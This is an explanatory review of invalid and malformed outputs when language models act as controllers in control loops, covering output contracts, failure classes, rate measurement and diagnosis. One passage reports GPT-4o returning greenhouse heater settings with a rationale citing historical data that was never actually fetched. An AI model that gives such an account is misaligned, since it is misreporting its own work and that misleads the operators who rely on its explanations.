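# Invalid and malformed outputs from language models in safety-critical control loops: measuring, preventing and containing them

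## What a language model does in a control loop and how its output can be invalid

A control loop is a repeated cycle that keeps a physical system near a desired condition. A sensor measures the system, a controller chooses a command, and an actuator, such as a heater, valve or brake, carries it out. The time between measurements is the sampling period. Each command has a deadline, normally within that period, because a command that arrives later is based on an outdated measurement.

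In a conventional control loop, the controller is a formula or a small program. A PID controller, the most common kind, computes its command from the present error, the accumulated past error and the error's rate of change. Model predictive control uses a mathematical model of the system to plan several steps ahead. Researchers have recently tried using a large language model as the controller. The usual motive, given by Rasheed, Ravik and San (2025) in *Large Language Models for Control*, is that an operator without training in control engineering can state a goal in plain words and change it later by rewording the prompt instead of retuning the controller. The drawback is that the controller now returns text, which may not be a command at all.

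Most of this work still happens in simulation. *Large Language Models for HVAC Operations in Building Energy Systems* (2026), a review of heating, ventilation and air conditioning, covers fifteen papers on control. Only two of them report on a real, occupied office, over a combined period of about seven and a half weeks.

### Three places for the model

The most direct arrangement lets the model choose every action. *Evaluating LLMs as Interpretable Controllers for Dynamical Systems* (Østensen, Mino Calero and colleagues, 2026) had five models regulate the temperature of a small simulated enclosure by returning a heater level from 0 to 1 and a fan command of 0 or 1 every 60 seconds. Rasheed and colleagues had already run almost the same task on hardware, a tabletop greenhouse with a 100-watt heater. In this arrangement the model is the only controller, and sending the prompt, generating the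 text, turning it into a command and checking the command must all fit inside one sampling period. If the period is 60 seconds and the model takes 50 to generate the text, ten seconds remain for the other steps.

In a less direct arrangement, the model writes setpoints, which are target values that a conventional controller then tries to reach. *Safety-Gated Agentic Supervisory Control on a Coupled Distillation Benchmark* (Rosenthal, 2026) describes a simulation in which a model writes two purity targets for a distillation column every five minutes and a conventional controller adjusts the flows. *ThermoLLM* (Bhatt, Lin and colleagues, 2026) uses the same arrangement for a simulated five-zone office building, where the model writes ten heating and cooling setpoints every 15 minutes.

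The slower pace leaves time for a much more demanding check. At each proposal, Rosenthal copies the state of the simulated column, runs the copy 30 minutes forward under the new targets, and blocks the proposal if the copy breaks any of nine limits. Meanwhile, the conventional controller keeps working towards the old targets. In their survey *Large Language Models in the Loop*, Du and Chan (2026) recommend this division of labour in general, with a fast inner loop running at millisecond rates and the language model adjusting that loop's parameters every few seconds or minutes. They recommend it because existing stability theory can handle it. Even so, a pair of targets can look reasonable and still endanger the plant a few cycles later, as Rosenthal points out.

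The model can also write a whole plan, which people or software check before anything moves. In December 2025 the Perseverance rover drove 210 and 246 metres on Mars in two drives along routes planned by Anthropic's Claude models, according to *NASA’s Perseverance Rover Completes First AI-Planned Drive on Mars* (2026) from the Jet Propulsion Laboratory (JPL), which runs the rover for NASA. Claude wrote the commands in Rover Markup Language, a special-purpose format based on XML, according to Anthropic's *Claude AI Powers NASA's First AI-Planned Mars Rover Drive*. Before sending the commands, engineers ran them through a virtual replica of the rover and verified more than 500,000 telemetry variables. A 60-second loop leaves no time for these checks. However, Mars is too far away for anyone to steer the rover live, so a mistake that survived the checks would have been hard to catch during the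 drive.

Plans can be quicker than this. In *From Detection to Action*, Vyas, Gill and colleagues (2026) let models propose recovery steps after a fault in a simulated process plant, test the steps in a simulator, and hand control to a safety system if there is no acceptable plan in time. On a liquid-mixing unit, the whole procedure took about 33 seconds on average with GPT-4.1-mini and 41 seconds with GPT-4o-mini. This delay would fit easily within Rosenthal's five-minute cycle, but not within a ten-second one.

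### From text to command

In all these arrangements, the model computes a probability for each token (a short piece of text, often a word or part of one) that might come next. The software running the model picks one token, appends it and repeats until the output ends. The text `"heater_pct": 40` is a run of likely tokens produced this way, and only other code connects it to a heater. The software usually picks tokens partly at random, so the same prompt can produce different outputs. Chattopadhayay and Halder (2026) write in *Belief-State Engine* that commercial services can vary their answers even at temperature zero, the setting meant to remove this randomness.

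The code that connects the text to the machine is the parser. Chattopadhayay and Halder define it as a function:

$$\psi : \mathcal{X}^* \to \mathcal{A} \cup \{\bot\}$$

Here $\mathcal{X}^*$ is the set of all strings of tokens, $\mathcal{A}$ is the set of actions, and $\bot$ is a symbol meaning "no action". Each string the model could write maps either to one action or to $\bot$. How the loop responds to $\bot$ is a separate decision; Chattopadhayay and Halder note that deployed systems usually retry or use a default action.

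The definition also shows what a language model is when someone uses it as a controller. Given the history $h$ of the loop so far, the probability of action $a$ is the probability that the model writes any text $y$ which the parser turns into $a$:

$$\pi(a \mid h) = P[\psi(y) = a]$$

The sum of these probabilities over all actions can be less than 1. The shortfall is $P[\psi(y) = \bot]$, the probability that this step yields no action. It is zero for a working PID controller, but for a language model it depends on the model, the prompt, the history and how strict the parser is.

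The builder needs an output contract to specify which texts should become actions. This is a written statement of the format, fields, values, units and deadline that the rest of the system accepts. An output is invalid if it breaks the contract. Part of the contract is usually a schema, a machine-readable description of the fields, their types and their permitted values. An output is malformed if the parser cannot read it or if it does not fit the schema. Malformed outputs are therefore only one kind of invalid output.

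### An invented tank heater

A small invented example makes the classes of failure concrete. A tank of water has an electric heater and an inlet valve. Every 10 seconds the loop measures the temperature and asks a language model for a command of this form:

`{"heater_pct": 0 to 100, "inlet_valve": "open" or "closed"}`

The command must arrive within the 10 seconds. The heater may not exceed 20% when the valve is closed. With the valve open, the temperature changes at each step by

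$$\Delta T = 0.04 \times \text{heater\_pct} - 0.6 \ \text{°C}$$

so the tank holds steady at 15%, cools by 0.6 °C per step with the heater off, and warms by 3.4 °C per step at full power. The water must not go above 90 °C.

Suppose the tank is at 72 °C. The table gives one output from each class of failure.

| Class of failure | Output | What is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Unparseable text | `At 72 °C I would hold the heater at 40 percent.` | It is a sentence, and the contract calls for JSON, a standard text format for data |
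| Wrong fields or types | `{"heater": "forty", "inlet_valve": "open"}` | The field name is wrong, and the value is a word instead of a number |
| Action that does not exist | `{"heater_pct": 40, "inlet_valve": "half_open"}` | The valve has only two positions |
| Value out of range | `{"heater_pct": 140, "inlet_valve": "open"}` | The heater stops at 100% |
| Action impossible in the present state | `{"heater_pct": 40, "inlet_valve": "open"}` | A technician has locked the valve shut for repairs |
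| Late or missing output | `{"heater_pct": 40, "inlet_valve": "open"}` | It arrives after 12 seconds |

Unparseable text is the easiest failure to deal with if the parser is strict, but a tolerant parser can extract a wrong command from it. Suppose a parser searches the text for the first number and uses it as the heater level. In the table's example sentence, that number is 72, which is the temperature. The tank then warms by 2.28 °C per step instead of the proposed 1.0 °C, and nothing in the logs looks wrong. Østensen and colleagues avoided this kind of text parsing by forcing their models to answer in JSON, one of several ways of restricting generation.

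A missing action and a wrong field can be hard to tell apart. A valve position of `half_open` is text in a field that takes text, so its type is right, but the tank's valve has no such position. A schema that lists the two permitted positions rules it out, but if the schema allows any text, the error surfaces later, perhaps in the valve's own software.

An output can also be invalid when each field is within its own range. `{"heater_pct": 60, "inlet_valve": "closed"}` passes any test that looks at one field at a time, since 60 lies between 0 and 100 and "closed" is an allowed valve state, but it breaks the 20% rule. The permitted range of one field depends on the value of the other, so the check has to read both. Rosenthal's distillation column has a similar rule. Each purity target has physical bounds, and the target for the top of the column must also exceed the target for the bottom.

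The last two rows of the table contain the same text, which would be a good command at another time. Both commands fit the schema, so neither is malformed, and the text alone doesn't reveal the fault. The checking code needs current information about the valve to reject the command for the locked valve, and a clock to reject the late one. In the plant that Vyas and colleagues simulated, GPT-4o-mini also made a state-dependent error. In runs where the main pump had degraded, it listed the pumps and valves that the recovery required and then switched on the main pump as well. That command was well formed and named an existing pump, but the pump should not have been started in that state.

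A late command can also do harm if the loop accepts it. Twelve seconds after the request, the tank has moved to its next step and the temperature in the prompt is out of date. At full power the error is 3.4 °C, which is a fifth of the remaining distance to the limit for a tank at 73 °C. Du and Chan compare a timeout to a lost packet in a control system that communicates over a network, because in both cases no new value arrives and the previous one stays in force. The comparison is useful because engineers have studied lost packets for decades, but it can't be used to tell whether the previous value is still a good one.

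There is no standard list of these classes, and other developers classify invalid outputs differently. In *Toward Self-Adaptive Physical AI*, Kaushik, Tan and Yu (2026) have language models manage a simulated wheat field, making one decision a day for 241 days. Before each action takes effect, ordinary code checks that it is valid, eligible, correctly quantified and properly encoded. These four checks correspond fairly well to existence, present state, range and format. Wrong types would presumably fall under encoding, and lateness is hardly an issue with a day between decisions.

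### The precedent from power grids

Builders of control software had to deal with invalid commands before language models existed. Grid2Op is an open-source simulator from RTE, the French transmission system operator, in which a program learns to run a power grid by switching lines and adjusting generators. Its action space is large and makes it easy to choose a command that cannot be carried out. Its developers have two terms for such commands.

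Grid2Op's *Action* documentation calls an action "ambiguous" if it makes no sense on any grid of that kind, such as reconnecting powerline 999 on a grid with 20 lines or changing 17 objects when there are only 16. An "illegal" action makes sense but is forbidden at the moment, such as reconnecting line 7 while a crew is painting its towers. The documentation compares this to Pac-Man, where moving up and down at once is ambiguous and moving left into a wall is illegal. In both cases the simulator substitutes a "do nothing" action and continues.

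According to its source code, Grid2Op forbids ambiguous actions in every scenario, whatever the rules of the game, whereas an illegal action may be legal in other circumstances. In the tank example, `half_open` is ambiguous and opening the locked valve is illegal.

Ambiguous and illegal actions need different remedies. *Graph-Enhanced Model-Free Reinforcement Learning Agents for Efficient Power Grid Topological Control* (Anguiano-Batanero, Fernández and Barbero, 2025) argues that a well-designed set of actions should never let an ambiguous one arise. Illegal actions require either code that tracks the state of the grid and removes forbidden options at each step, or training that discourages the program from choosing them. In a loop with a language model, a fixed schema can prevent ambiguous actions because it doesn't need to change from one step to the next. Illegal actions need a validator,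 which is deterministic code that accepts or rejects each parsed command using current information.

Even with clear definitions of illegal and ambiguous actions, the boundary between them in Grid2Op is untidy. A power setpoint above a generator's maximum counts as illegal. A request to change a generator's output faster than its physical ramp limit is intelligible, but a Grid2Op tutorial explains that it counts as ambiguous. The source code's list of ambiguous actions also includes switching a generator on too soon, which depends on what that generator did earlier. A count of ambiguous actions meant to measure bad formatting would therefore include some physical violations. A builder can put such cases in whichever class is convenient, as long as the contract records the choice before counting begins.

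Anguiano-Batanero and colleagues describe another Grid2Op category that neither word covers, "erroneous" actions, which the simulator accepts but which lead to a state where it cannot find a solution to its power-flow equations. These actions pass the checks on their form and on the rules, so the problem appears only when the simulator tries to compute their effects.

### Valid but wrong

An output can meet every line of the contract and still be a bad or unsafe command. Take the tank at 88 °C and the output `{"heater_pct": 100, "inlet_valve": "open"}`. The JSON is correct, both values are permitted, the valve works, and the command arrives on time. One step later the water is at 91.4 °C, above the limit. Rearranging the temperature formula gives the largest heater level that keeps the next step within bounds:

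$$\text{heater\_pct} \le \frac{90.6 - T}{0.04}$$

At 88 °C this is 65%. The builder could write that inequality into the contract, and full power at 88 °C would then be invalid, as an action impossible in the present state. So whether a command is invalid or merely wrong depends partly on how much of the physics the contract includes. Some wrong commands stay valid however long the contract gets. If the tank is at 60 °C and the target is 75 °C, a command to switch the heater off is within every limit but is still wrong, because the tank needs heat.

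Rasheed and colleagues asked GPT-4o to raise the temperature in their greenhouse system from 28.4 to 31.0 °C, using data from an earlier experiment as a guide. The query that should have fetched the data never ran, but the model still returned a heater level of 0.75 with the fan on, and a rationale that cited the historical data. Both settings were in range, but no evidence supported them, and the fan is this greenhouse's main means of cooling. Rasheed and colleagues suggest checking that the data have arrived before the system accepts an action. That check would catch this error, but not one in which the model had the data and misread them.

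The experiments by Østensen and colleagues separate the form of an output from its quality more clearly, because all five models had to answer in the same JSON structure. With no restriction on heater or fan use, Qwen-3 14B followed the target temperature with a mean error of 0.086 °C. The two smallest models, Gemma-3 1B and Phi-4 Mini, left the fan running and the heater low while the enclosure stayed several degrees too cold. These models are small by current standards, so their poor control is weak evidence of how a present-day model would perform. Whatever the model's size, a format can ensure that the heater field contains a number, but the number may still be wrong.

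From the loop's side the two kinds of failure look quite different. When an output is invalid and the checks work, the loop learns that it has no usable command and can turn to a fallback. When an output is valid but wrong, the loop carries it out. Du and Chan express this in the language of control theory: a plausible but wrong output is "a bounded disturbance, not an erasure". They write the model's output as the ideal value plus an error $\delta$, and observe that if the lower-level controller responds smoothly to its settings, the resulting disturbance to the physical system is at most a constant times the size of $\delta$:

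$$\|\Delta\kappa\| \le L_\kappa \|\delta\|$$

In the tank with the valve open, each percentage point of error in `heater_pct` shifts the next temperature by 0.04 °C. The contract limits the heater to 0 to 100, so a valid command can be off by at most 100 points, which shifts the temperature by at most 4 °C per step. This bound is somewhat reassuring at 60 °C but much less so at 88 °C, and the errors add up if the model repeats them. Du and Chan present their argument as a design template rather than a theorem. It needs a credible limit on the size and frequency of the model's errors, and they think the existing surveys agree that this limit is missing.

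Even a good command can fail when the machine carries it out. *Frontier LLMs Enter the World of Robotics* (2026) compares models as controllers of robot arms. Its control software first checks whether the arm can physically make a proposed movement and whether the command fits the interface. It then separately records the action the model proposed, the command the software issued and the outcome the sensors detected. A gripper can close exactly as commanded and still miss the object, which would look like a success in a log that contained only the commands.

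## Measuring how often outputs are invalid

A model's documentation won't tell a builder how often the model will fail to return a usable command in a particular loop. The builder has to run the loop and count. The basic figure is the invalid-output rate:

$$\text{invalid-output rate} = \frac{\text{outputs that break the contract}}{\text{all requests, before any retry}}$$

A second figure, the fallback rate, is the share of decisions that the fallback makes. Suppose the tank heater's loop makes 1,000 decisions, the model's first answer is invalid in 20 of them, and a second request produces a valid answer in 17 of those 20. The invalid-output rate is 2% and the fallback rate is 0.3%. The fallback rate depends on the retry rule as well as on the model. If a builder publishes only the 0.3%, readers cannot tell how often the loop used part of its ten seconds on a second request.

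### Setting up the count

The contract and the parser both have to be final before the first trial, because changing either one partway through can make the earlier and later counts incomparable. For example, `{"heater_pct": 60, "inlet_valve": "closed"}` is invalid if the contract includes the 20% rule and valid otherwise. Even a small repair to the parser can change the measured rate of invalid outputs while the model stays the same. If either one must change, the builder can run the new version over all the saved outputs and count again.

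Measuring the rate of invalid outputs requires the loop to save the raw text of every answer, its arrival time and any error code. The benchmark script in *Trace2Policy* (2026), which covers an automated pipeline for checking shipping documents, did not log its calls to the language model. To count them afterwards, the researchers had to compare the reason recorded for each decision with a list of known templates. A call that crashed or returned something other than JSON left the reason "default-pass". In one run, 13.5% of the documents had gone to the model and none had received a successful answer. Every call had returned HTTP 502, a server error, so the model had produced no output and the run was no evidence about its formatting.

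A server error belongs in the count because, like a malformed answer, it leaves the tank without a new command. It needs its own class because a better prompt won't fix it. *Communication and Verification in LLM Agents towards Collaboration under Information Asymmetry* (2025), in which models move objects between bins, uses scripts with fixed rules to classify each error from the logs, so the same log always gets the same labels. An attempt to reach an unreachable bin has its own class, but "invalid action" covers both answers in the wrong format and answers that ran past the token limit. A builder would want to separate these two, since raising the limit might fix the overlong answers but not the format errors.

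Valid but wrong outputs need a separate count because the parse rate doesn't detect them. *Uncertainty-Aware Sequential Decision Rules for Event-Triggered LLM Invocation in Streaming Systems* (2026) compared two models on engine-monitoring data, and the parser could read every answer from both. Yet in 20 of the study's 1,600 diagnoses (1.25%), the model reported low or medium severity when the anomaly score was high enough to suggest a failing component.

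Finally, the report should give the rates before and after retries. In their work on process plants, Vyas and colleagues measure recovery after a reprompt separately from overall success and track the extra tokens that reprompts use.

### How the counting rules change the rate

The largest count comes from a study outside the field of control. *Detecting Cryptographically Relevant Software Packages with Collaborative LLMs* (Hirsch, Raab and colleagues, 2026) asked five locally run models whether each of about 65,000 Linux packages was relevant to cryptography. The answer had to be a JSON object with three fields. The parser repaired missing quotation marks and brackets and accepted small differences in format between models, but 0.11% to 1.74% of the answers, depending on the model, were still unusable.

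The rate of invalid answers did not rise or fall consistently with model size. The smallest model, a 2.1 GB version of Phi-3, had the fewest invalid answers, 72, and the largest, at 6.9 GB, had the most, 1,137. But a 5.2 GB DeepSeek model failed less often (0.15%) than a 3.9 GB Mistral model (0.49%). All five models are small and old by current standards, so their rates are a poor guide to present-day models, but the lack of a consistent pattern is a reason to measure a model's rate instead of guessing it from size. Phi-3 was also not especially accurate, despite having the fewest invalid answers. In a sample of 390 packages that the researchers labelled by hand, it wrongly flagged 46% of those unrelated to cryptography.

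Many of the largest model's failures were consistent formatting errors, which Hirsch and colleagues say further work on the parser could have corrected. Its 1.74% failure rate therefore depends partly on the parser. A parser that accepted only correct JSON would have given all five models failure rates at least as high as the published ones.

A lenient parser lowers the measured rate of invalid outputs but can produce wrong commands, as when the tank parser took 72 °C for a heater level. *Local Agreement Does Not Imply Global Consensus in LLM Panels* (2026), a study of groups of models that exchange estimates, includes a similar parser that accepts the first standalone whole number from 1 to 100, even when the model has added text that the instructions forbid. A builder who saves the raw text can run a strict and a lenient parser over the same answers and report both rates. The difference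 between the rates is the share of answers for which the lenient parser guessed the command.

The measured rate of invalid outputs can depend even more on the unit of counting than on the parser. *REASONING COMPILER* (2025) uses a language model to suggest ways of speeding up compiled programs, with several suggestions at each step of a search. The software discards invalid suggestions and records a fallback only if every suggestion in a step is invalid. The fallback rate was 0% for GPT-4o mini and 17.20% for a 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model. If each step had three suggestions that failed independently, a fallback rate of 17.2% would mean that 56% of the suggestions were invalid. The robot-arm software in *Frontier LLMs Enter the World of Robotics* also lets the model offer several candidate movements, and carries out the highest-ranked one that passes its checks. Counting only failed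 decisions there would leave out many rejected candidates.

In the other direction, a whole run can count as one failure. If each decision fails independently with probability $p$, the chance of at least one failure in a run of $n$ decisions is

$$1 - (1-p)^n$$

The tank heater's controller makes a decision every 10 seconds, or 8,640 a day. If 0.01% of its outputs are invalid, 58% of days will include at least one.

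The accuracy of single decisions does not convert so simply into a success rate for complete runs. *System1-Arena* (2026) found three models that each made the right choice in 67.8% of individual steps but succeeded in 26.5%, 17.4% and 5.7% of complete runs. The single-step test starts each step from a recorded state, whereas in a live run one wrong decision can change every state after it. An invalid output can have the same effect if the fallback moves the system into an unfamiliar state.

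Some published figures leave out failures. *Local Agreement* began with 135 trials of one task, of which 23 produced nothing usable. The researchers excluded four more, mostly for long stretches without a valid answer, and replaced those four with new trials. The final set of 112 trials has no fallbacks. The paper reports all these numbers, but a reader who saw only the final set would not know that 27 of the original trials, or 20%, had dropped out. Yu, Kong and colleagues (2026), in *Examining Social Attribution in LLM Reasoning*, exclude invalid answers when they calculate accuracy. Under that rule, a model that gives 90 valid answers to 100 questions and gets 81 right scores 90% instead of 81%. This may be reasonable in a study of social judgment, but a control loop also has to handle the ten invalid answers.

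Control systems often do nothing when a model's output is invalid, and the performance score can then fail to show how often this happened. In *AgriManager* (Gui, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), language models managed crops in three simulators, deciding every few days whether to fertilise or irrigate. When the parser found no legal action in an answer, the simulator applied neither fertiliser nor water. Scores were scaled so that never acting gets 0 and following standard agronomic rules gets 1. An untrained Qwen3-4B model that wrote out its reasoning before each decision broke the format every time in a maize task in one simulator, DSSAT, and so scored 0. In another simulator, Cycles, the same model broke the format in about a third of its decisions but still scored 0.98, presumably because a field needs nothing on many of those days. Someone who saw only that score would not know that about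 a third of the model's answers were unusable.

A bad score is hard to interpret without a count of invalid outputs. *LLMLight* (Lai, Xu and colleagues, 2023), an early test of language models on simulated traffic lights, reported travel times, queues and waiting times but no invalid-output rate. In one dataset, the average journey took 1,306 seconds when an untuned Qwen2-0.5B controlled the lights, compared with 598 seconds when they changed at random. The model may have chosen the wrong lights, or the parser may have found no choice in many of its answers, and travel time alone can't show which.

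### A traffic-signal study with a before and after

*A Dual Large Language Models Architecture with Herald Guided Prompts* (Guo, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports counts of invalid outputs for two versions of a traffic light controller. The controller, HeraldLight, chooses which of four signal phases gets the green light and for how long, up to 40 seconds. The model writes the phase and duration between tags, and a small parser extracts them. A forecasting module adds predicted queue lengths to the prompt.

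The model that makes the decisions, called the agent, is a Llama-3.1-8B fine-tuned to imitate ChatGPT. The full system adds ChatGPT itself as a critic. The critic reviews the agent's outputs, writes corrected versions of the faulty ones and scores both versions. The agent then trains on the scored pairs.

The count comes from the most demanding training scenario, an hour of simulated traffic at 16 intersections in Hangzhou with 6,984 vehicles. The agent alone produced 558 faulty outputs in 6,048 interactions (9.23%), while HeraldLight produced 9 in 5,525 (0.163%).

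This 57-fold improvement can't be read as an improvement in validity, because Guo and colleagues count "hallucinations", which they define as outputs that are incoherent in context, repetitive or in violation of a constraint. A green light of 50 seconds violates a constraint and is invalid. But a repetitive output might be a valid command that gives the same road the green light again, and an incoherent one might be either unreadable or a readable command that doesn't serve the longest queue. Without a breakdown of the 558, we can't tell how many were invalid in the sense used here. The rate of invalid outputs could also be higher than 9.23%, because the definition doesn't cover late answers. The model took 9.09 seconds on average to process a batch of requests.

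It is also unclear which outputs the second count covers. According to the paper's abstract, the critic corrects the agent's outputs, which would make 0.163% the rate after repair. In the paper's algorithm, however, the simulator carries out the agent's action first, and the critic's correction is used only as training data. On that reading, 0.163% is the agent's own rate after more training. The difference matters to a builder because only repair requires a second model call within the deadline.

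The two denominators differ by 8.6%, and Guo and colleagues interpret the drop as a sign of more stable decisions. But the model chooses how long each green light lasts, so it may have made fewer decisions per hour because it chose longer greens.

Adding the critic to the fine-tuned agent cut the average journey time in this scenario by only 1.9%, from 303.6 to 297.9 seconds. Either most of the faulty outputs did little harm, or the simulator handled them well enough. The untuned Llama-3.1-8B, the weakest controller in the study, never completed the task, so there is no rate of faulty outputs for it.

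### Published rates from control tasks

The table also includes the office building task from Bhatt and colleagues and a chase between two spacecraft in a video game, from *Large Language Models as Autonomous Spacecraft Operators in Kerbal Space Program* (Carrasco, Rodriguez-Fernandez and Linares, 2025).

| Task and source | Model | Year | What counts as a failure | Denominator | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
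| Traffic lights, Guo and colleagues | Fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B | 2025 | Incoherent, repetitive or constraint-violating output | 6,048 interactions | 9.23% |
| Traffic lights, Guo and colleagues | The same with a ChatGPT critic | 2025 | As above | 5,525 interactions | 0.163% |
| Maize in DSSAT, for profit, Gui and colleagues | Untrained Qwen3-4B with reasoning | 2026 | Parser finds no legal action | Decisions | 100% |
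| Maize in Cycles, Gui and colleagues | Untrained Qwen3-4B with reasoning | 2026 | As above | Decisions | 33% to 37% |
| Maize, same simulator as in training, Gui and colleagues | Trained Qwen3-4B with reasoning | 2026 | As above | Decisions | At most 0.1% |
| Maize, different simulator from training, Gui and colleagues | Trained Qwen3-4B with reasoning | 2026 | As above | Decisions | Mean 11.3%, highest 91.4% |
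| Office building, Bhatt and colleagues | GPT Sol-6 | 2026 | Output fails format or setpoint checks; no retry | Decisions, one every 15 minutes | 0.0744% |
| Spacecraft pursuit, Carrasco and colleagues | GPT-3.5; Llama 3 8B | 2025 | Function-call error that ends or freezes the run | Apparently runs | 36.8% and 37.5%; 9.09% |

These rates can't be used to rank the models. The spacecraft figures appear to be failure rates per run, so the rate per decision was probably far lower. The building figure is a fallback rate, which is comparable with an invalid-output rate only because that loop never retries and none of its requests to the model's server failed.

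The rate of invalid outputs can vary widely even for one model under one definition. Gui and colleagues recorded a rate of 0.000 in every setting when the untrained Qwen3-4B answered without writing out its reasoning. When it did write out its reasoning, the rate was at most 0.5% of decisions in their weather tests but reached 43.8% in one test with a changed set of sensor readings. A published rate therefore applies to a particular combination of model, prompt and contract, and a builder who changes any of them needs to measure the rate again.

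### How many trials are enough

Suppose the tank heater's builder sends 1,000 test requests and every output is valid. The true rate may still be above zero. If each request fails independently with probability $p$, the chance of seeing no failures in $n$ requests is $(1-p)^n$. The 95% upper bound is the value of $p$ at which this chance falls to 5%:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

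If a test of 1,000 requests produces no invalid outputs, the 95% upper confidence bound on the invalid-output rate is about 0.3%. A system that makes 8,640 decisions a day could therefore pass this test and still produce about 26 invalid outputs a day.

The same formula gives the length of test needed for a stricter target. At one decision every 10 seconds, the tank makes about 3.15 million decisions a year. To show with 95% confidence that it has fewer than one invalid output a year, the builder needs $3/n$ to be below 1 in 3.15 million, which takes about 9.5 million decisions, or three years, without a failure. A single failure raises this to about 4.7 years. A hundred simulated tanks running in parallel could collect three years of decisions in 11 days, provided the simulated states resemble those of the real tank.

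When a test finds some failures, the true rate could be higher or lower than the observed rate. HeraldLight's nine faulty outputs in 5,525 give a 95% interval of about 0.07% to 0.31%, again if the failures are independent. On the tank, that would be 6 to 27 faulty outputs a day.

The least reliable assumption in all these calculations is that failures are independent. When a tank holds steady at 72 °C, the model receives almost the same prompt every 10 seconds. If it mishandles one, it may well mishandle the next. A thousand valid answers at 72 °C are also poor evidence that answers will be valid at 88 °C. An outage makes every request fail until it ends, as happened in *Trace2Policy*.

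The published counts show this clustering. In *Local Agreement*, one trial with a Qwen model had a fallback rate of 37.87%, although no condition in that task averaged more than 3.18%. Gui and colleagues tested nine models, three trained on each simulator, and ran each model on the two simulators it had not trained on. In one of these 18 tests the model failed in 91% of its decisions, in six it failed in 10% to 25%, and in the other 11 it failed in less than 10%, so hardly any of the tests had a failure rate near the 11.3% average. Hirsch and colleagues' five models had 1,824 failures in total on 1,765 different packages, so 59 failures were on packages where another model had already failed. If the failures had fallen on packages at random, about 14 such repeats would be expected. Some inputs seem to be harder to answer in the right format, whichever model receives them.

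Clustering makes a test worth less than its number of trials suggests. Statisticians correct for this with the design effect, which Hirsch and colleagues used to estimate how much their five models' verdicts overlapped. They found that five verdicts held about as much information as 1.6 independent ones. For trials that come in groups of $m$, with a correlation $\rho$ between trials in the same group, the effective number of trials is

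$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (m-1)\rho}$$

Suppose the tank's 1,000 test requests came from ten stretches of 100 consecutive decisions, with a correlation of $\rho = 0.1$ within each stretch. The effective number of trials is then 92, and the upper bound rises from 0.3% to about 3.2%, or roughly 280 invalid outputs a day. The builder has to assume a value for $\rho$, because it can't be estimated from a test without failures. Many short stretches from different starting temperatures would be better evidence than a few long ones.

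How much a retry helps also depends on whether failures are independent. With an invalid-output rate of 0.3% and one retry that fails independently, the tank would need its fallback about 28 times a year. If the retry fails half the time because the prompt has hardly changed, the tank would need it about 13 times a day.

A three-year test also requires the model to stay the same throughout. *Local Agreement* reports that its researchers could not verify that each model's version stayed the same during the study, because a commercial service can change a model without changing its name. A builder who runs the model on local hardware can at least keep the weights fixed. With a hosted model, the builder has to keep counting invalid outputs after the loop goes live and treat a jump in their rate as a possible change of model.

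## Finding the cause of an invalid output

A model can follow a format in thousands of answers and then break it, because ordinary generation never checks the answer as a whole. The format survives only if none of the tokens picked along the way breaks it. Suppose the tank command `{"heater_pct": 40, "inlet_valve": "open"}` takes 16 tokens, each with a 0.1% chance of breaking the format. The chance of an invalid command is then

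$$1 - 0.999^{16} \approx 1.6\%$$

or about 137 invalid commands a day. With the same error rate per token, an answer of 300 tokens would be invalid 26% of the time.

In practice, most errors are likely to occur at a few tokens. After `"inlet_`, the next token is almost certain to be `valve`. The first token is less certain, because the model may begin with a sentence instead of a brace. After `"heater_pct":` it may write a quotation mark, which turns the number into text, and after the closing brace it may add an explanation. If the error rates at these three points are 1%, 0.3% and 0.3%, and zero everywhere else, the total is again 1.6%, but the builder has only three faults to look for. An early error also affects the rest of the answer, because the model continues from what it has already written.

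*Less Is More* (2026), a case study of a word game for phones, applies the same formula to whole fields. Cutting the answer from five fields to two roughly doubled the success rate. If fields fail independently, each field failed about 21% of the time. The model had only 0.6 billion parameters, so a larger one should do much better.

### Changing one thing at a time

Tests that reuse saved answers take the least effort. In *Why Does Structured Output Fail?*, Verma (2026) asked nine OpenAI and Anthropic models for answers that fit a schema described in the prompt, and 1,126 of 3,997 attempts failed. In one set of 178 answers from Claude Sonnet 4.6, 28 failed, 18 of them because a text field was too long. To confirm that the length limits caused these 18 failures, Verma checked the same 178 answers against a schema with higher limits. All 18 passed, and the other ten still failed. Running the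 model again would have given weaker evidence, because it would have written different answers.

Error messages can mislead. *templar* (2026), a study of templates for radiology reports, describes models that stopped generating their JSON in the middle of a string and started again, which the parser reported as an invalid control character. Reading the answers by eye can also be unreliable. Verma labelled 100 failures by hand without seeing the labels from a classification program, and the two sets agreed on only 69. In 18 of the 31 disagreements, Verma could not confirm by eye a length violation that the validator had reported.

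If the saved answers don't show the cause, the builder can send the same prompts again with one thing changed. They need to run each version many times, since a single valid answer may be luck.

| Possible cause | Sign in the log | Test that isolates it |
|---|---|---|
| Code fence or extra prose | Text before the first brace or after the last | Strip the extra text and validate the saved answer again |
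| Number written as a string | Quotation marks around a number | Validate the saved answer with type conversion off, then on |
| Missing or misplaced field | Error names a required or unknown field | Send the same state with fewer fields in the schema |
| Truncation | Stop reason is "length"; brackets left open | Raise the token limit |
| Repetition | One phrase or entry appears many times | Count duplicates, then change the sampling settings |
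| Leaked reasoning | Deliberation before or instead of the command | Switch reasoning off |
| Refusal | Apology or safety message, no command | Keep the numbers and reword the description |
| Long history | Failures increase as the prompt grows | Send the latest state without the history |
| Compressed weights | Nothing distinctive in a single answer | Run the same prompts on the uncompressed model |
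| Changed version | Failure rate jumps on a particular date | Resend old prompts and compare with the saved answers |
| Variation at temperature zero | Same prompt, different answers | Resend one prompt many times, at quiet and busy hours |
| Network error or timeout | Error code, or no text at all | Send a trivial request at the same moment |
| Disturbing input text | Failures follow one source of text | Replace that text with a neutral placeholder |

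### Fences and extra prose

Models tend to put JSON inside a code fence, a pair of lines of three backticks that mark a block of code in Markdown, a common text format. *Less Is More* attributes this to the large amount of training text in which JSON appears inside fences. A parser that requires a brace as the first character rejects the whole answer.

The clearest count comes from a task outside control. In *LLM Judges Have Dark Current*, Usami, Hara and colleagues (2026) had models judge which of two texts better answered a request and return the verdict as JSON with a single field. The parser rejected 211 of 612 replies (34%) from a compressed copy of Devstral Small 2, all because the JSON was wrapped in a Markdown code fence.

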